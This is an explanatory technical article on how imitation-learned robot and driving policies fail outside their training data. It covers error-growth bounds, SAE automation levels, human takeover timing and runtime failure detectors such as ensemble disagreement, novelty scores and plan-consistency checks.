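# Recovering control when an AI system leaves the region its training covered

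## What training coverage means and who can take over

Engineers often train the controller for a robot arm or a self-driving car on recordings of people doing the same job. The controller tends to work well in situations like the recorded ones, but it can fail in situations the recordings did not contain, and then a person or a simpler automatic system has to take over. This is hard because someone has to notice the trouble in time, and whoever takes over needs a while to understand what is going on. Robotics researchers study the problem mostly with an operator who steps in when a robot goes wrong. Driving researchers study it with people in simulators and on roads, and crash investigators study the cases that ended in crashes.

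### How a policy learns from demonstrations

A policy is the learned rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes the classic form of training data as a set of pairs $D = \{(s_i, a_i)\}_{i=1}^{M}$, where $a_i$ is the action the expert took in state $s_i$. The expert can be a person, or a program too slow to run on the machine itself.

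Behavior cloning trains a policy on these pairs by ordinary supervised learning, much as one trains an image classifier on labelled photographs. The training procedure adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make the average mismatch small:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),\, a_i\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(s_i)$ is the policy's action in state $s_i$, and $\ell$ measures how far that action is from the expert's. For steering, $\ell$ could be the squared difference between the two wheel angles.

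That sum includes only states the expert visited. If a good driver never came near the ditch, no term penalises a policy for steering into it from the edge of the road. The policy will still produce a steering angle there, because a neural network gives some output for any image, but it is extrapolating. Extrapolation often works. As Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out, unseen cases can share enough structure with the recorded ones for the policy to handle them. But in operation the policy's own actions affect which states come next, so one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where more mistakes follow (compounding error).

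Training coverage is the set of situations well represented in a policy's training data, and a state beyond that set is "outside coverage".

### ALVINN and the road edge

An early road follower shows how good demonstrations can leave a gap in coverage. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered a modified Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University using a small camera image and a laser range finder. *ALVINN*, Pomerleau's 1989 paper on the system, describes a first version trained on 1,200 simulated pictures of roads, seen from many positions and angles, rather than on a human's driving. The correct answer for each picture was the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. The training examples therefore routinely included views from a van pointing at the verge. The network drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus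 at half a metre per second.

Pomerleau wanted to train on real driving instead, but the 1989 paper already contains a warning that a network that sees only accurate driving does not learn to return to the road centre after a mistake. Pomerleau took up this problem in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. People steer down the middle of the road, so their recordings hardly ever show a van half off it, and a network that strays there has no example to follow.

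Pomerleau created the missing states by using software to shift and rotate each camera image. This made 14 extra copies, in which the van appeared up to 1.25 metres to one side and turned by up to 6 degrees. Each copy needed its own steering label, because the driver's steering was right only for the van's real position. Pomerleau used a simple steering model to compute the direction that would take the displaced van to the point the driver had been aiming for, a fixed distance ahead. After training on about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive a road at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

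No human demonstrated a recovery in that scheme. It used geometry to produce both the image and the correct steering, which was possible because the camera's position relative to the ground was known and the right steering for a displaced van is easy to calculate. Neither condition holds for a robot arm that has just knocked over a cup. Even on the road the method has a limit, because the training data still doesn't cover a van three metres off the centre.

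### Coverage comes in degrees

ALVINN also shows why training coverage has no clear boundary. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau reports that a network trained on simulated roads with gentler bends than the test road produced confused output at a sharp curve. As a bend tightens, the training data gets thinner and the policy's steering less reliable, with no particular radius at which the bend stops being familiar.

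A situation can also drop out of coverage after the system has trained on it. Because ALVINN kept learning as the person drove, a long straight stretch near the end of training could erase what it had learned about curves and make it steer straight ahead everywhere. Partly to prevent this, Pomerleau kept a stock of 200 varied examples and replaced only 15 at a time.

A single image is often not enough to tell whether a state is inside training coverage. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) treats the policy's action as a function of a history, $a_t = \pi_\theta(h_t)$, where $h_t = (o_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1})$ contains all observations so far and all earlier actions. The history matters because tasks have phases. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot told to find a cup, wash it and put it in a set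 place. A cup beside the sink can look the same before and after the wash, so a policy that receives only the current image cannot tell whether the cup has been washed. If the demonstrators always washed the cup first, a robot carrying an unwashed cup to the shelf is in a situation the data does not contain, even though each camera frame resembles many recorded ones.

### Unfamiliar, wrong and failed

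People often run together a state outside coverage, a wrong action and a failure. Any of them can occur without the other two.

A robot may still grasp a cup well when the cup sits on a new tablecloth, even though that state is outside its training coverage. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes more generally that observations unlike the training data do not always lead to failure. For this reason, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) looks for several unfamiliar observations in a row, together with high uncertainty about the next action.

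A system can also act wrongly in situations its training covered. Pomerleau tested the 1989 network on new simulated images from the same generator that made its training images. About 10% of the time, its answer was more than two steps from the correct one, on a scale of 45 steering directions. A single bad answer may not matter much on the road, because the network gives a new steering command for the next image before the van has moved far.

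A robot can fail even after choosing a sensible action in a familiar state. Suppose its gripper closes and misses a cup. Gao and colleagues stress that the miss alone doesn't establish the cause, because the robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been unsuitable, or the arm may have moved too late. If the arm was late, the policy may still have picked the right action.

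A system outside its training coverage often performs badly without failing outright. Pomerleau trained ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van, on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, and it drove that road without trouble. When it drove in the opposite direction, with the ditch on the left, the van swerved from side to side because the network had come to rely on the ditch more than on the road. The network was outside its coverage, but it kept the van on the road, so anyone counting only road departures would have recorded a success.

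The distinction determines what to repair, since new training data can fill a gap in coverage but will not speed up a slow arm. It also determines what an alarm should detect. An alarm that sounds at every unfamiliar image will often call people over harmless changes, such as a new tablecloth.

### Who can take over

In a car, the obvious person to take over is the driver on board. A robot usually has an operator, who may stand next to it or work through a remote control. Vehicles with nobody at the wheel can have a remote helper. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering society's standard also known as J3016, distinguishes two very different jobs for this helper. A remote driver steers and brakes in real time. A remote assistant only gives information or advice while the vehicle continues to drive itself, for instance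 by looking through the cameras and confirming that a large object in the lane is an empty bag.

The last candidate is an automatic fallback, which is what the system does by itself when no human takes over in time. SAE International uses "fallback" more broadly, to include a human who resumes driving. The usual aim of an automatic fallback is to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.

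For road vehicles the SAE levels assign the duty to watch and the duty to act.

| SAE level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who acts at the system's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Warnings or momentary help at most | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Steering or speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | Steering and speed | Driver, throughout | Driver, without waiting for an alert |
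| 3, conditional automation | All the driving, under set conditions | System | A user on standby, when the system asks or the vehicle evidently fails |
| 4, high automation | All the driving, under set conditions | System | System |
| 5, full automation | All the driving, wherever a human could drive | System | System |

The biggest change for the human is from Level 2 to Level 3. A Level 2 driver has to monitor the road and the system the whole time. A Level 3 user only has to be receptive, which SAE International compares to being able to notice a fire alarm without having watched it. A Level 3 system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after it alerts the user to take over. The September 2026 revision of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* adds plainer descriptions of the levels. It describes Level 2 with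 the phrase "continual driver supervision" and says Level 3 needs a human to drive after an alert or an evident malfunction.

A driving automation level is based on who should be watching under the design, so it isn't evidence that anyone is. In SAE International's own example, a driver who ignores the road at Level 1 still has the role of driver. The level also applies to whichever feature is switched on, rather than to the car, so one person can be a driver on the ramp and a standby user in a traffic jam ten minutes later.

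The levels also give little information about training coverage, because they are based on the operational design domain, the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds) for which the designers built a feature. Designers specify this domain in writing, whereas coverage depends on what the training data contains, so a situation can fall within one and outside the other. SAE International describes a Level 4 vehicle that meets unannounced roadworks inside its design domain and cannot get past them without help. At Level 3, the system must request a takeover when it is about to leave its design domain or when it detects a failure that stops it from driving reliably. A policy that drifts outside its coverage on an approved road, with every sensor working, arguably meets neither condition unless the designers have built something to detect the drift.

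This standard covers only motor vehicles on roads, not robot arms. Whoever deploys a robot arm has to decide who watches it and who acts.

### From departure to retraining

One of SAE International's cases, a Level 3 highway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines, illustrates the typical order of events in a takeover.

1. Departure. The system enters a state outside coverage, or in this case outside its design domain, when the lane lines fade. Nothing has to go wrong yet. The car in the example gets through a short stretch with the help of a digital map and the vehicle ahead.
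2. Detection. A piece of software, or a watching human, recognises the problem. The gate is the rule, or the person, that decides when control passes between policy and human. In the example the gate lets the first faded stretch go by and acts on a later, longer one.
3. Request. The system sends a takeover request, a signal that asks the human to resume control. The time budget runs from this moment until the system reaches its limit or the car hits something. At Level 2 there may be no request at all, and the driver has to do the detecting.
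4. Human response. The driver puts down the phone, looks up, works out what is happening and acts. Takeover time runs from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, to the first deliberate control input. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, note that some researchers stop the clock earlier, when the hands return to the wheel. That moment changes little from one scenario to another and may be mostly reflex. They count from the request until the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal past 10% of its travel. If nobody responds, the fallback has to do the rest.
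5. Stable control. A first input can be a bad one, such as a panicked jerk of the wheel. This step is complete when the human has the car steady in its lane, or the robot arm still and clear of obstacles.
6. Return of control. The policy resumes once the state is familiar again. If it gets control back too early, the sequence starts over.
7. Retraining. Engineers add the recorded takeover to the training data, so that the next policy has an example to follow there. Interactive imitation learning is built around this step: an expert labels or corrects the states that the learner itself reaches, which are just the ones ordinary demonstrations leave out.

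Every step up to stable control must fit within the same few seconds. If a detector waits two seconds to be sure, the driver has two seconds less to respond, and if the driver takes longer to look up, less time remains for the fallback. The total time available depends first on how quickly a policy's errors grow once it has left familiar states.

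## Estimating how fast errors grow outside the training data

Testing a policy on held-out demonstrations gives its error rate in states the expert visited, but to plan a takeover, a designer needs to know how far off course the system will go after a mistake, and how soon. Theorists' estimates range from no growth in the error to a doubling at every step, mostly because they make different assumptions about the task.

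### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gave the classic estimate of how fast errors grow. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps (its horizon), and the policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states the expert visits. Each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean a step spent off the road. The argument for their bound has three parts.

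1. Until its first mistake, the policy does what the expert would have done, so it meets the states the expert would have met. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$, the error rate on expert states at that step. These rates average $\epsilon$.
2. After the mistake the policy may be outside coverage, where $\epsilon$ gives no information. The pessimistic assumption is that it never gets back. A first mistake at step $t$ then adds at most $T-t+1$ to the cost, one for that step and one for each step left.
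3. Adding up over all the steps where the first mistake could happen gives the bound.

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost and $\pi^*$ is the expert. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps where an error can occur, and the other from the number of steps left for cost to accumulate afterward, so doubling the task's length quadruples the bound. If the error rate is the same at every step, the first sum is $\epsilon T(T+1)/2$, about half the final bound.

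This growth does occur in some tasks. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence and receives its own previous output as input. One wrong output makes the next ones wrong until another error cancels it, so the expected number of mistakes grows with $T^2\epsilon$ while $\epsilon$ is small.

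Take a policy with $\epsilon = 0.0001$, which agrees with the expert 99.99% of the time, on a task of 1,000 steps. If it never recovers from a mistake, the chance that it is off course at step $t$ is $1-(1-\epsilon)^t$, and the expected number of steps off course is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{1000}\left(1 - 0.9999^{\,t}\right) \approx 48.$$

The bound for the same case is 100. Neither figure describes a typical run, because about 90% of runs contain no mistake and the rest spend an average of about half the task, or several hundred steps, off course.

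If something corrects each mistake immediately, the system spends only one step off course per mistake, and the expected total time off course is $T\epsilon = 0.1$ steps. This is almost 500 times less than without correction, even though the error rate per step is the same.

### What a mistake costs if an expert takes over

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell turned that difference into a second bound. Let $Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ be the total cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and leaving every later step to the expert. Let $u$ be a number large enough that, for every state the policy can reach and every action it could take there,

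$$Q^{\pi^*}(s,a) - Q^{\pi^*}(s,\pi^*(s)) \le u.$$

In words, $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert acts from then on. It measures recoverability: a small $u$ means that an expert can undo any single mistake cheaply. Ross and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

The proof replaces the expert with the policy one step at a time. It starts with the expert in control of the whole task, then has the policy take only the first step, then the first two, and so on up to $T$. Each replacement changes one action and leaves everything after it to the expert, so it adds at most $u$, and nothing if the policy agrees with the expert at that step. The policy disagrees with probability $\epsilon$ on average, so $T$ replacements add at most $uT\epsilon$.

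Unlike the $\epsilon$ in the quadratic bound, the $\epsilon$ in this bound is the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches. Measuring it takes more than recorded demonstrations, because someone has to run the policy and ask an expert what the right action would have been in each state. Interactive methods such as DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in the same paper, train the policy on those answers to keep this error rate low.

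This is why a cloned policy's errors can grow quadratically even in a task where mistakes are easy to correct. If a van strays from the road centre, $u$ is small because a human driver can easily bring it back, even if the network steering it cannot. A small $u$ helps only if the person or system in control can recover, and a takeover is one way to ensure that.

The size of $u$ depends on the worst effect a single action can have. If the expert can always recover from a mistake within a few steps, $u$ stays at a few steps however long the task is. If the robot can drop a glass early on that it needs for the rest of the task, $u$ is close to $T$ and the bound is again about $T^2\epsilon$. In the 1,000-step example, $u = 20$ gives a bound of 2 steps and $u = 1{,}000$ gives 100.

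For a human takeover, even a correctly measured $u$ is optimistic, because it assumes the expert takes control at the next step, and a real operator takes longer. Suppose the operator takes over $d$ steps after the mistake and then needs $r$ steps to get back on course, and the policy does nothing useful in the meantime. Each mistake then leads to about $d+r$ steps off course, and the expected total is roughly $T\epsilon(d+r)$ as long as mistakes are rare. At ten steps per second, an operator who responds in five seconds and recovers in two gives $0.1 \times 70 = 7$ steps off course, far fewer than 48 but far more than 0.1.

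That sum assumes $r$ is fixed, but a robot that has been going wrong for five seconds may be harder to rescue than one that has just started, or impossible to rescue.

### When longer tasks need no extra demonstrations

The error bound scales with $T^2$ for cloning and with $uT$ for interactive training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this gap disappears under certain assumptions, so the two bounds are a weaker case for interactive training than they seem.

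They asked how performance depends on the number of recorded runs, $n$. In their set-up each run earns a total reward between 0 and $R$, and training chooses from a set $\Pi$ of possible policies, so $\log|\Pi|$ measures how much there is to learn. The older analysis of cloning gives a shortfall in reward of order $RT\log|\Pi|/n$. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$ and the shortfall grows with $T^2$. Foster and colleagues analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy according to how improbable it rated the expert's recorded action. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall is at most

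$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The shortfall no longer has the extra factor of $T$. If every step earns a reward, the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$, as it does with interactive training. If a run earns a single point for finishing, the shortfall doesn't depend on the length of the task.

The key is to count runs that contain a disagreement between the policy and the expert, instead of counting steps. The two pass through the same states until they first disagree, so a run is equally likely to contain a disagreement whichever of them is in control. A run that contains one loses at most $R$. With $n$ recorded runs, training can reduce the share of such runs to the order of $\log|\Pi|/n$, however long the runs are.

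The quadratic bound still holds. A policy that makes a mistake at 0.01% of steps and never recovers will still spend about 48 of 1,000 steps off course. The newer result concerns how many demonstrations it takes to reach a given error rate. The older analysis combined the highest error per step that the data allowed with the most damaging way of spreading those errors over runs, and under these assumptions the two cannot occur together. Foster and colleagues also proved that interaction cannot do better in general. They built a task with two states and two actions, in which a single mistake lowers the total reward by at most 1, and showed that every method, interactive or not, can lose reward of order $T/n$.

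The assumptions matter as much as the result:

- The set $\Pi$ must contain the expert's own policy, a condition that theorists call realizability.
- The policy must use the same parameters at every step. With separate parameters for each step there is $T$ times as much to learn, the $T^2$ returns, and interactive training regains its advantage.
- The expert must always act the same way in the same state. With a variable expert, the number of demonstrations can have to grow with $T^2$ when every step earns a reward, and interaction doesn't remove this in general. The growth is only linear if no single action can change the outcome much, for better or worse.

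Almost all neural-network controllers share parameters across steps, so realizability is usually the doubtful assumption for a robot. It can fail when the expert relies on memory but the policy receives only the current image, as in the cup-washing example. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) defines the resulting misspecification error as error that neither a better algorithm nor more computation can reduce, and notes that much of the earlier theory assumes there is none.

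Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. Even if some available policy stays close to the expert over the whole task, log-loss training can select one whose squared distance from the expert grows in proportion to the horizon. They proved that every objective that sums a separate loss for each step can have this problem, including those used in interactive training. A method that avoids it exists in principle, but they showed, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can remove the growth entirely for one simple class of models.

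The experiments in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* fit its theory. Foster and colleagues trained imitators on a simulated two-legged walker and on the Atari game Beamrider, with horizons from 50 to 500 steps. As the horizon grew, the shortfall hardly changed for the walker and shrank slightly for Beamrider. It grew on a task of closing open brackets in the right order, where longer strings require a more complicated policy. In each case the expert was a neural network with the same architecture as the imitator, so the imitator was able to represent the expert's policy (realizability). This isn't guaranteed when people demonstrate a task for a robot, so the experiments are weak evidence about that case.

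Foster and colleagues also describe a case where interaction helps for a reason unrelated to the horizon. In a two-step task, the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but correcting a wrong first action is simple. A learner with only recordings must learn the pattern, while an interactive learner can ignore it and learn the correction. They call the example somewhat contrived, but setting a knocked-over cup upright may well be easier to learn than never knocking one over.

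### Small errors in continuous actions

All the bounds so far treat an action as either right or wrong. That suits button presses, but a steering angle can be off by a hundredth of a degree. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) describe a simple family of functions for which $n$ noise-free examples are enough to bring the typical error down to about $1/n$, yet the learner should still expect to match the exact value essentially nowhere. If each action is counted as right or wrong, the learner's error rate is 1 and the bound $T^2\epsilon$ is useless. We therefore need to measure how large the errors are and whether the machine shrinks or enlarges them.

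Control engineers describe this with stability. Take two runs of the same machine with states $x_t$ and $x'_t$ and commands $u_t$ and $u'_t$ (here $u$ is a command, not the cost of a mistake). Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong form of stability, which requires constants $C \ge 1$ and $0 < \rho < 1$ such that

$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^{t}\|x_1-x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|.$$

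Because $\rho$ is below 1, the effect of every past difference fades. With $C=1$ and $\rho=0.9$, a command that is always off by 1 mm can push the machine at most $1+0.9+0.81+\dots = 10$ mm off course, however long the run. A ball in a bowl behaves like this, but a broom balanced on a fingertip does not, because the smallest tilt grows unless someone corrects it.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that imitating an expert can be unsafe even when the machine is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. They construct tasks of this kind in which any learner restricted to smooth, deterministic policies can do worse than the expert by at least a constant times $1.05^T$ times the training error, up to a cap, where $T$ is the number of steps. At that rate, an error doubles about every 14 steps and is about 130 times larger after 100.

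The core of the proof uses a state made of two numbers and a learner that faces one of two machines without knowing which. Both machines are stable without control. The expert keeps the first number at zero, so the recordings only show how to control the second. In one of the machines, the first number would grow by itself, and only its link to the second number keeps it from growing. The expert's recorded response to the second number cancels that link.

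A policy that copies the recordings therefore cancels the link too. With one choice of constants, each step then multiplies any error in the first number by $1.4+a$ in one machine and by $-0.9+a$ in the other. Here $a$ is the policy's own response to the first number, which is a guess because no demonstration shows it. The error shrinks only if the multiplier lies between $-1$ and $1$, and the two multipliers are 2.3 apart, so no choice of $a$ puts both in that range. The best compromise, $a=-0.25$, makes the error 15% larger at every step in both machines. Each expert avoids this problem because it is matched to its own machine. A policy that did nothing would also be safe, so the danger comes entirely from copying the expert in one direction and guessing in the other.

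Errors can be worse if the machine is unstable on its own. For such systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound on error that grows as $2^T$, again up to a cap. It applies to every algorithm that learns only from expert demonstrations and to every kind of policy. They also show that more varied data can avoid this exponential growth. If the expert stabilises the machine and the recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path, the error of plain behavior cloning grows at most in proportion to $T$. Pomerleau's shifted camera images were an early way to get that spread, and adding noise to the expert's commands during recording is another.

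These are worst cases. The simulated walker that Foster and colleagues used also has continuous actions, and its imitators' errors did not grow over 500 steps. A designer has to measure the growth rate on the actual system rather than take it from a theorem.

### Why looking less often can help

Simchowitz and colleagues tested several kinds of policy on their hard but stable system, measuring how far each drifted in a direction where the expert stays at zero. An ordinary network that chose one action at a time drifted further and further. As it trained, its drift in operation got worse while its error on held-out expert data fell, so choosing the version with the lowest validation error would have meant choosing a bad one.

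A diffusion policy did better, even with single actions. Such a policy starts from random noise and refines it into an action, so it can produce different actions in the same state. Action chunking, in which the policy observes once and then carries out several actions (here four or eight) before observing again, improved the results further. The chunked versions showed no exponential error growth. Random commands and no commands both eventually beat every learned policy, because this machine settles by itself.

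Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain why chunks can help. While a chunk runs, a stable machine damps the existing error before the policy can react badly to it. They prove that chunks above a modest minimum length keep the total deviation within a constant multiple of the training error, however long the task is. This requires the machine to be stable without feedback from the policy. Many robot arms meet this condition because the policy only sets a target position and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there. On an unstable machine, the error grows while the chunk runs.

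Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) point to a different mechanism in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* They tested delayed policies, which choose a fresh action at every step but use an observation from several steps earlier. An older observation contains less accumulated error, so it looks more like the training data. They prove that if the dynamics are smooth and the policy predicts the expert's later actions well, a chunk or delay of $k$ steps lowers the worst-case growth from $2^T$ to about $(k+1)^{T/k}$. With $T=100$ and $k=10$, it falls from roughly $10^{30}$ to $10^{10}$. Both numbers are far too large to be realistic forecasts for a real arm, but they show the direction of the effect. If each command is an absolute target position, the growth is much smaller, of order $T^2$ for single actions and $T^2/k$ with chunks or delays.

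Their simulated tests used human demonstrations from two standard sets of robot-arm tasks, Libero and Robomimic. These are some of the success rates, in per cent:

| Tasks | Single actions | Action chunks | Delayed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 |

On a real Franka arm, with three tasks and 50 trials of each policy per task, single-action policies again did much worse than chunked ones, and a delayed policy closed much of the gap. Lazzati and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to chunked policies acting like an average of several predictors. Some of the benefit of chunking has little to do with compounding error. People tend to pause before they change direction, for instance while gripping a drawer handle, and a policy that receives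 only the current image has no record of how long it has already waited.

Chunks can also delay a human takeover. A policy that carries out a chunk of ten actions at 15 per second doesn't respond to anything new for two-thirds of a second. If the gate can only act between chunks, the human may have to wait that long for control, so the gate should be able to interrupt a chunk.

### Judging whether a person has time to help

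If a deviation grows by a constant factor $g$ at each step, the number of steps it takes to get from size $e$ to the largest tolerable size $L$ is

$$N = \frac{\ln(L/e)}{\ln g}.$$

For a system that takes ten steps per second, this gives the following times until the limit:

| Growth per step | Starting at 1/1,000 of the limit | Starting at 1/10 of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 s | 23 s |
| 5% | 14 s | 4.7 s |
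| 20% | 3.8 s | 1.3 s |
| 100% | 1.0 s | 0.3 s |

The right-hand column matters most for a human supervisor, because people tend to notice a deviation only once it is a fair fraction of what the system can tolerate. It also gives the time gained by making the initial error ten times smaller, or by detecting it at a tenth of the size. That gain is almost five seconds at 5% growth but only a third of a second at 100%, so better training alone will not give a human enough time to intervene in a system that fast.

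Some deviations grow linearly rather than exponentially. A car travelling at 30 metres per second with its heading one degree out drifts sideways at about half a metre per second, so it is a metre off line after two seconds. The driver still has less time to correct this error than many that grow exponentially. A designer should work out how many seconds are available for correction before considering whether the growth is linear or exponential.

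A sensible first test is to see what happens when the commands stop. A robot arm that holds its position can often wait minutes for an operator, unless it is pouring something or pressing on something, but a car at speed or a drone in the air can't.

The next test is to run the learned policy in simulation or at low speed, nudge the system slightly, and record how far it ends up from an undisturbed run. If the difference fades no matter how the system is nudged, the policy and machine are stable together. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, in this case, the extra cost for a smooth policy is at most a fixed multiple of its training error. If the difference grows, its growth rate gives an estimate of $g$. The nudges should include directions in which the demonstrations never moved, because the error grew in those directions in the two-machine example. The test covers only the states that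 someone thought to try.

Recoverability needs a separate test because $u$ assumes that an expert takes over immediately. An engineer can let the policy go wrong, have an expert take over after one, two or five seconds, and record how much worse the outcome is after each delay. If the outcome worsens gradually, a late takeover is still worth having. A sudden drop shows when a takeover stops being useful. If the drop comes immediately, as with a dropped glass, no takeover will undo the damage and the effort has to go into preventing the mistake.

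A person can help if there is time to detect the error, respond and recover before the deviation reaches the limit. Suppose an alarm sounds when the deviation is a tenth of the limit, and the operator needs three seconds to respond. If the deviation grows 5% per step, the operator then has 1.7 seconds to bring the robot back, which may be enough. At 20% per step, the robot passes the limit before the operator responds. In that case, the designer has to slow the task down, change the controller so that errors shrink, or rely on an automatic fallback.

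## Deciding when control should pass to a human and back

An operator can use the seconds before a robot reaches its limit only if something starts the takeover in time. Ideally, the gate that triggers the takeover would compare each action the policy is about to take with what an expert would do, but the expert's action isn't known during operation. Instead, a monitor computes a score that tends to rise when the policy is likely to fail, and the gate calls the human when the score crosses a threshold. Every known score misses some kinds of failure. Because real departures from the training region are rare, a threshold that looks strict can still produce mostly false alarms.

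### Disagreement within an ensemble

Engineers can train several policies instead of one, giving each a different random sample of the demonstrations. In familiar states the recorded actions pull all of them toward the same answer. Elsewhere nothing does, so their answers tend to spread apart. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, measured this spread with a quantity they call doubt:

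$$d(o_t) = \|\mathrm{diag}(C_t)\|_2$$

Here $C_t$ is the covariance matrix of the ensemble's outputs for the observation $o_t$, and its diagonal holds the variance of each output, such as steering angle and speed.

The measure of doubt was tested in a driving simulator, on a two-lane road with parked cars to weave between. The policy had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started from states with doubt below a threshold and 7.5 when it started from states above it, although both groups of states came from the same narrow range of positions, headings and speeds.

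An ensemble can also agree on a wrong answer, because its members all learn from the same demonstrations. If every recording has a ditch on the right, as in Pomerleau's dirt-road example, all the members may learn to rely on the ditch.

### Novelty

Novelty scores use the observation rather than the policy's output. The simplest kind turns each camera image into a list of numbers (an embedding) and measures the distance from the current image's embedding to the nearest one in the training data.

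Random network distillation avoids storing the images. It starts with a network $f_T$ whose weights are random and fixed, and trains a second network $f$ to reproduce the outputs of $f_T$ on the training data. The score is the remaining error,

$$D(x) = \|f_T(x) - f(x)\|^2,$$

which stays small for inputs like those $f$ trained on and tends to grow for others. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared it with a score of their own, logpZO. They train a network that gradually turns ordinary observations into Gaussian noise. A familiar observation should end up near the centre of that noise, so the squared distance from the centre serves as the score.

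All these scores measure unfamiliarity, and *RAFAIL* (2026) notes that they usually can't separate failures from harmless deviations. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), two simulated robots had to close boxes whose sizes differed from those in training. They still succeeded 41% of the time, but three detectors based on embedding distance raised an alarm in every successful run. With boxes of familiar sizes, the same detectors raised no alarm in at least 95% of successful runs.

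### Predicted chance of success

A state can be familiar and still be risky. Threading a ring over a peg is hard however many demonstrations include it, and neither novelty nor ensemble disagreement need be high there. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore train a network to estimate

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t'=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\,\mathbf{1}_G(s_{t'})\right],$$

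where $\mathbf{1}_G$ is 1 in a state that counts as success and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. In training, the target value is 1 at the goal, and elsewhere it is $\gamma$ times the network's own estimate for the next state. The risk of a state is $1-Q$.

Because of the discount, this estimate depends on the number of steps left as well as the probability of failure. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state 100 steps from certain success has $Q \approx 0.37$, so the beginning of a long task can look risky just because the end is far away. The estimate is also unreliable in states unlike those the network trained on, so ThriftyDAgger relies on it only where novelty is low.

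### Inconsistency between successive plans

Policies that use action chunks provide another signal almost for free. Suppose a policy plans steps 1 to 16, carries out eight of them and then plans steps 9 to 24. Both plans cover steps 9 to 16. In a familiar situation the two versions should be close, while a large difference means that the policy has abruptly changed its plan. Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewind-IL*, measure the mean squared difference,

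$$\mathrm{TIDE}_t = \frac{1}{TD}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\left(\hat{A}_{t-1,\tau,d} - \tilde{A}_{t,\tau,d}\right)^2,$$

where $\tilde{A}_t$ is the new plan, $\hat{A}_{t-1}$ combines the earlier ones, $T$ is the number of overlapping steps and $D$ the number of action dimensions, such as joint angles.

Some changes of plan are innocent. A diffusion policy that can pass an obstacle on either side may choose left at one moment and right at the next, simply because its outputs are random. Agia and colleagues handle this by drawing a whole batch of plans each time and comparing the two batches as distributions. Their method, STAC, adds up the differences over the run:

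$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat{D}\big(\bar{\pi}_{ik}, \tilde{\pi}_{(i+1)k}\big)$$

The policy makes a new plan every $k$ steps, at $t=jk$, and $\hat{D}$ is the distance between the old and new plans' distributions over the actions where they overlap. The running total of $\hat{D}$ responds to sustained mild jitter as well as to a single large change.

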